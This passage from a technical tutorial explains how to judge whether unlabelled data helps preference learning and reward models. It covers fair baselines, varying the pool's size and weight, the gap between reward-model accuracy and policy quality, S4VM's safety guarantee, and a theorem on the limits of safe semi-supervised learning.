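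These results come from older networks, and large pretrained models have since made the baseline even stronger. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) repeats the comparison with vision models pretrained on large collections of images. Across 12 settings, fine-tuning on a few labelled images per class often matched or beat the semi-supervised methods when both were tuned fairly. The paper also reports that the fine-tuned models are accurate enough to produce good pseudo-labels, so the unlabelled pool may still be useful.

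For preference learning, a fair baseline should start from the same pretrained model, receive a similar number of training updates, and use any techniques that do not depend on the unlabelled pool, such as SURF's cropping of clips. If the pool consists of behaviour that people chose to record as examples, a second baseline should simply imitate all of it.

Tuning needs labels as well, and researchers often have more of them than a real user would. In one common image test, they train on 1,000 labels but choose their settings with about 7,000 others. Oliver and colleagues calculated that it takes nearly 20,000 labels to be 95% confident that a measured error is within one percentage point of the true one. When they cut the tuning set to a tenth the size of the training set, they could no longer tell the methods apart.

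Testing both reward models on the same held-out comparisons reduces noise, because only the comparisons on which they disagree affect the result. The difference may still be due to chance. Suppose the models disagree on 30 of 200 comparisons, and the one trained with the unlabelled pool is right on 20 of those. It is then five percentage points more accurate overall, but if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time.

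### Varying the pool's size and weight

Comparing a single unlabelled pool with no pool can be misleading, because the result may depend on the pool's size. The user can keep the labelled set fixed, double the pool several times and repeat each test with different random samples. The user should also vary the weight of the unlabelled term, starting from zero. At zero, the method should perform like the labelled-only baseline. If it doesn't, something other than the pool differs between them.

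| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Performance rises with the pool and then levels off | The pool is informative, but the labels or the model now limit performance | Stop adding to the pool and buy labels |
| Performance rises and then falls | The model is wrong, or the unlabelled term has grown too strong | Repeat with the total weight of the pool held constant |
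| Any positive weight does harm | The assumption linking the pool to quality is probably wrong | Change the features or drop the pool |
| The pool helps with few labels and harms with many | The pool makes estimates more precise but biases them | Lower the pool's weight as labels accumulate |
| Results vary greatly between runs | The optimiser reaches different local minima, or there are too few labels | Use several starting points and report all the results |
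| Nothing changes | The pool adds no information, or its weight is too small | Raise the weight before giving up |

The second pattern is easy to misread, because a penalty like MESSI's grows with the pool, and that growth alone could lower performance. If performance still falls when the total weight is held constant, the model is the more likely cause. Cozman and Cohen suggest using unlabelled data in this way to test whether a model's assumptions are correct.

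Oliver and colleagues found the first pattern when they trained a network to read house numbers with 1,000 labelled images and a growing number of unlabelled ones. Performance levelled off at about 80,000 unlabelled images for every method, then seemed to get slightly worse for two methods, including pseudo-labelling.

They also tested unlabelled pools that did not match the task. The network had to distinguish six kinds of animal, with 400 labelled images of each. The unlabelled images came from four classes, and they varied how many of these were among the six animals. With enough mismatch, adding the pool could give a higher error than leaving it out. They did not retune the methods for each pool, so better settings might have reduced the harm. MESSI's unfavourable pool, in which nobody followed the expert's reward, is a comparable case for trajectories.

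A user can run a similar test by adding recordings from an obviously irrelevant source. If these help as much as the real pool, the improvement probably comes from longer training or from the smoothing effect of the extra term, not from information about good behaviour.

### Judging the policy as well as the reward model

The held-out comparisons should come from people and play no part in training or tuning. Agreement with the reward model's own pseudo-labels is no substitute, because training on those labels reinforces the model's confident errors. A reward model that accurately predicts human judgements can still lead to a bad policy.

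One reason is that accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while training can also depend on the size of the difference. Suppose a language model chooses between two responses, giving the first a probability p. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of the first response is

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

With p = 0.5, rewards of 1 and 0 give a gradient of 0.25, while rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 give 0.0025. Both reward models rank the responses correctly, but the policy at first learns a hundred times more slowly from the second.

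*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports an experiment on this effect. The researchers took the reward they treated as the truth and shrank the differences between the responses' scores while keeping their order. This produced a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores varied little. A language model trained with it did worse than models trained with less accurate reward models.

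Using a pool can change these differences without changing accuracy. A similarity penalty like MESSI's tends to shrink them, and training on confident pseudo-labels tends to widen them. The scale of the reward doesn't affect a planner that finds the exact best policy, so this problem mainly concerns policies trained by gradient steps.

A reward model's accuracy can also improve without benefiting the policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models' benchmark scores with the performance of language models trained on them using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Low scores gave a rough warning of poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models that were about equally good. The strongest harm came from using a reward model built on a different starting model from the policy, in which case even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve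 the policy. A pool of unlabelled data that raises a benchmark score by ten points may therefore make no difference to the final model, or may leave it worse if the prompts or models do not match.

Another reason is that the policy can reach situations missing from the held-out comparisons. The car did this when the max-margin method's first reward led it to avoid the right lane altogether.

The user should train one policy with the unlabelled pool and one without it, using the same training budget, and compare how they behave. For driving, this could mean counting collisions and near-collisions in a simulator. For a language model, people can compare the two models' responses to new prompts without knowing which model wrote which. If the reward model trained with the pool is more accurate but its policy is worse, the user should first check the responses or drives that the reward model scores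 highest, because errors there influence the policy most.

### Methods meant to do no harm

Some learning methods are designed to keep unlabelled data from doing harm. Li and Zhou (2011), in *Towards Making Unlabeled Data Never Hurt*, observe that a few labels and a large unlabelled pool usually leave several wide gaps where a boundary could go. An ordinary semi-supervised support vector machine picks one gap. Their safe version, S4VM, finds several very different candidate boundaries and chooses labels for the pool that would do well whichever candidate is correct.

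It compares each possible labelling with that of a support vector machine trained on the labels alone. If a candidate were the truth, a new labelling would correct some of that machine's mistakes and introduce some new ones. S4VM chooses the labelling that maximises, for the least favourable candidate,

corrected mistakes − λ · new mistakes

where λ sets how cautious it is.

Suppose there are two candidates. If the first is correct, the labelled-only machine is wrong about drives 1, 2 and 3. If the second is correct, it is wrong about drives 3 and 4. With λ = 3, S4VM changes only the label of drive 3, which gains one correct label in either case. If the two candidates disagreed with the labelled-only machine about entirely different drives, S4VM would keep all the original labels.

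Li and Zhou prove that S4VM is never less accurate on the pool than the labelled-only machine if λ is at least 1 and the true labelling is one of the candidates. Keeping the labelled-only machine's labels scores zero against every candidate, so the best labelling scores at least zero against the worst candidate. Since the true labelling is a candidate, the best labelling also scores at least zero against it, and so corrects at least as many mistakes as it introduces.

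The paper tests the method on 23 data sets with two versions of the support vector machine. The table gives the paper's counts of how often each method did significantly worse or better than a machine trained only on the labelled data. These counts add up to 44 comparisons.

| Method | 10 labels: worse | 10 labels: better | 100 labels: worse | 100 labels: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joachims's procedure | 12 | 13 | 17 | 10 |
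| Candidate with the lowest objective | 6 | 8 | 3 | 15 |
| Equal vote of the candidates | 15 | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| S4VM | 0 | 12 | 0 | 14 |

S4VM was never significantly worse, but the theorem does not explain this result, because it assumes that the true labelling is among the candidates. If it had been, the best candidate would have classified everything correctly, but with ten labels the best candidate's accuracy averaged only about 74%. Li and Zhou acknowledge that the condition seldom held, and suggest that combining several boundaries helps anyway.

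Caution also means giving up some large gains. On one artificial data set with ten labels, Joachims's procedure raised the accuracy of a linear machine from 54.5% to 78.3%, while S4VM reached only 54.6%. Across all the data sets with ten labels, S4VM improved accuracy by an average of 0.5 percentage points with linear boundaries and 0.9 with curved ones.

A simpler safeguard is to leave out the risky unlabelled examples. In *Improving Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines Through Unlabeled Instances Selection*, Li and Zhou use hierarchical clustering to select only the examples that are very likely to help. They report that, across 88 settings, this method was much less likely to do harm than existing methods.

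### Why no method is safe for every labelling

Krijthe and Loog proved that, for some linear classifiers, no method can guarantee a lower total loss on the labelled and unlabelled data than the labelled-only classifier, whatever the true labels of the unlabelled data are. Their theorem covers those trained with a convex loss that never rises as the score moves further towards the correct side, such as the logistic or hinge loss.

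To see why, take any classifier that differs from the labelled-only one. Its loss on the labelled data cannot be lower, because the labelled-only classifier already minimises that loss. An opponent can then label each drive in the pool so that the loss on that drive does not fall either. If the new classifier scores the drive higher than the labelled-only one does, the opponent labels it bad, and if it scores the drive lower, the opponent labels it good. For example, if a bad drive's score rises from 0.5 to 2, its logistic loss rises from 0.97 to 2.13.

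The argument does not cover the squared loss, (1 − y·f(x))², which rises again when a score goes beyond 1 on the correct side. Moving a score from 3 to 1 lowers the squared loss from 4 to 0 if the drive is good and from 16 to 4 if it is bad. Krijthe and Loog show that safe improvements are possible with losses of this kind. But a lower loss does not necessarily mean better decisions, since the classifier in this example accepts the drive both before and after the change.

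The theorem is compatible with S4VM's guarantee because the two rest on different assumptions about the pool. Krijthe and Loog allow any labelling, including the one that makes the new classifier look worst, while Li and Zhou allow only the labellings on their list. The theorem also concerns the loss, whereas S4VM's guarantee concerns the number of correct labels. But the same limit applies to accuracy. If the labelled-only machine already classifies the whole pool correctly, changing any label is a mistake, so a method that is safe for every possible labelling can never change any of that machine's labels.

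A method's safety guarantee is therefore only as reliable as its assumption about which labellings are possible. In the examples where two bell curves overlap and the best boundary is not in the sparsest region, a list of boundaries through sparse regions could leave out the best one. We can detect this with a random labelled sample, but not from S4VM's objective.

### Using a pool or buying more labels

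Using an unlabelled pool well takes time, computation and labels for tuning, even though collecting it may be easy. One way to judge whether the pool is worth using is to work out how many extra labels would give the same improvement.

Suppose a labelled-only model has an error of 20% with 100 labels and 15% with 200, and that each further doubling reduces the error by about the same amount. If adding an unlabelled pool to the first 100 labels reduces the error to 17%, the pool is worth about 50 extra labels, which would take an assessor less than two hours at two minutes each. The pool would be worth much more if an expert had to watch a long drive to provide each label, or if the error fell slowly as labels were added. The Llama reward model that He and colleagues trained is an example of the second case, since its pool was worth about 131,000 labels.

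Oliver and colleagues suggest that using an unlabelled pool is most likely to be the right choice when there is no large labelled data set from a similar task to learn from first, the labelled examples are a random sample from the pool, and there are enough labels to measure accuracy reliably. Learning from expert demonstrations usually doesn't meet the second condition. For language models, the first is often not met either, because developers can start from a reward model already trained on many other people's preferences.

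The user can also choose examples from the pool to label. Cozman and Cohen think this may be the pool's most valuable use, and recommend considering it whenever possible. For preference learning, good candidates include drives from groups that contain no demonstration, and pairs that the reward model scores confidently but that resemble its known mistakes. Examples chosen this way can correct the model faster than random ones, but they don't represent the pool as a whole, so the user should keep them apart from the random samples when estimating the good share or the accuracy of the pseudo-labels.
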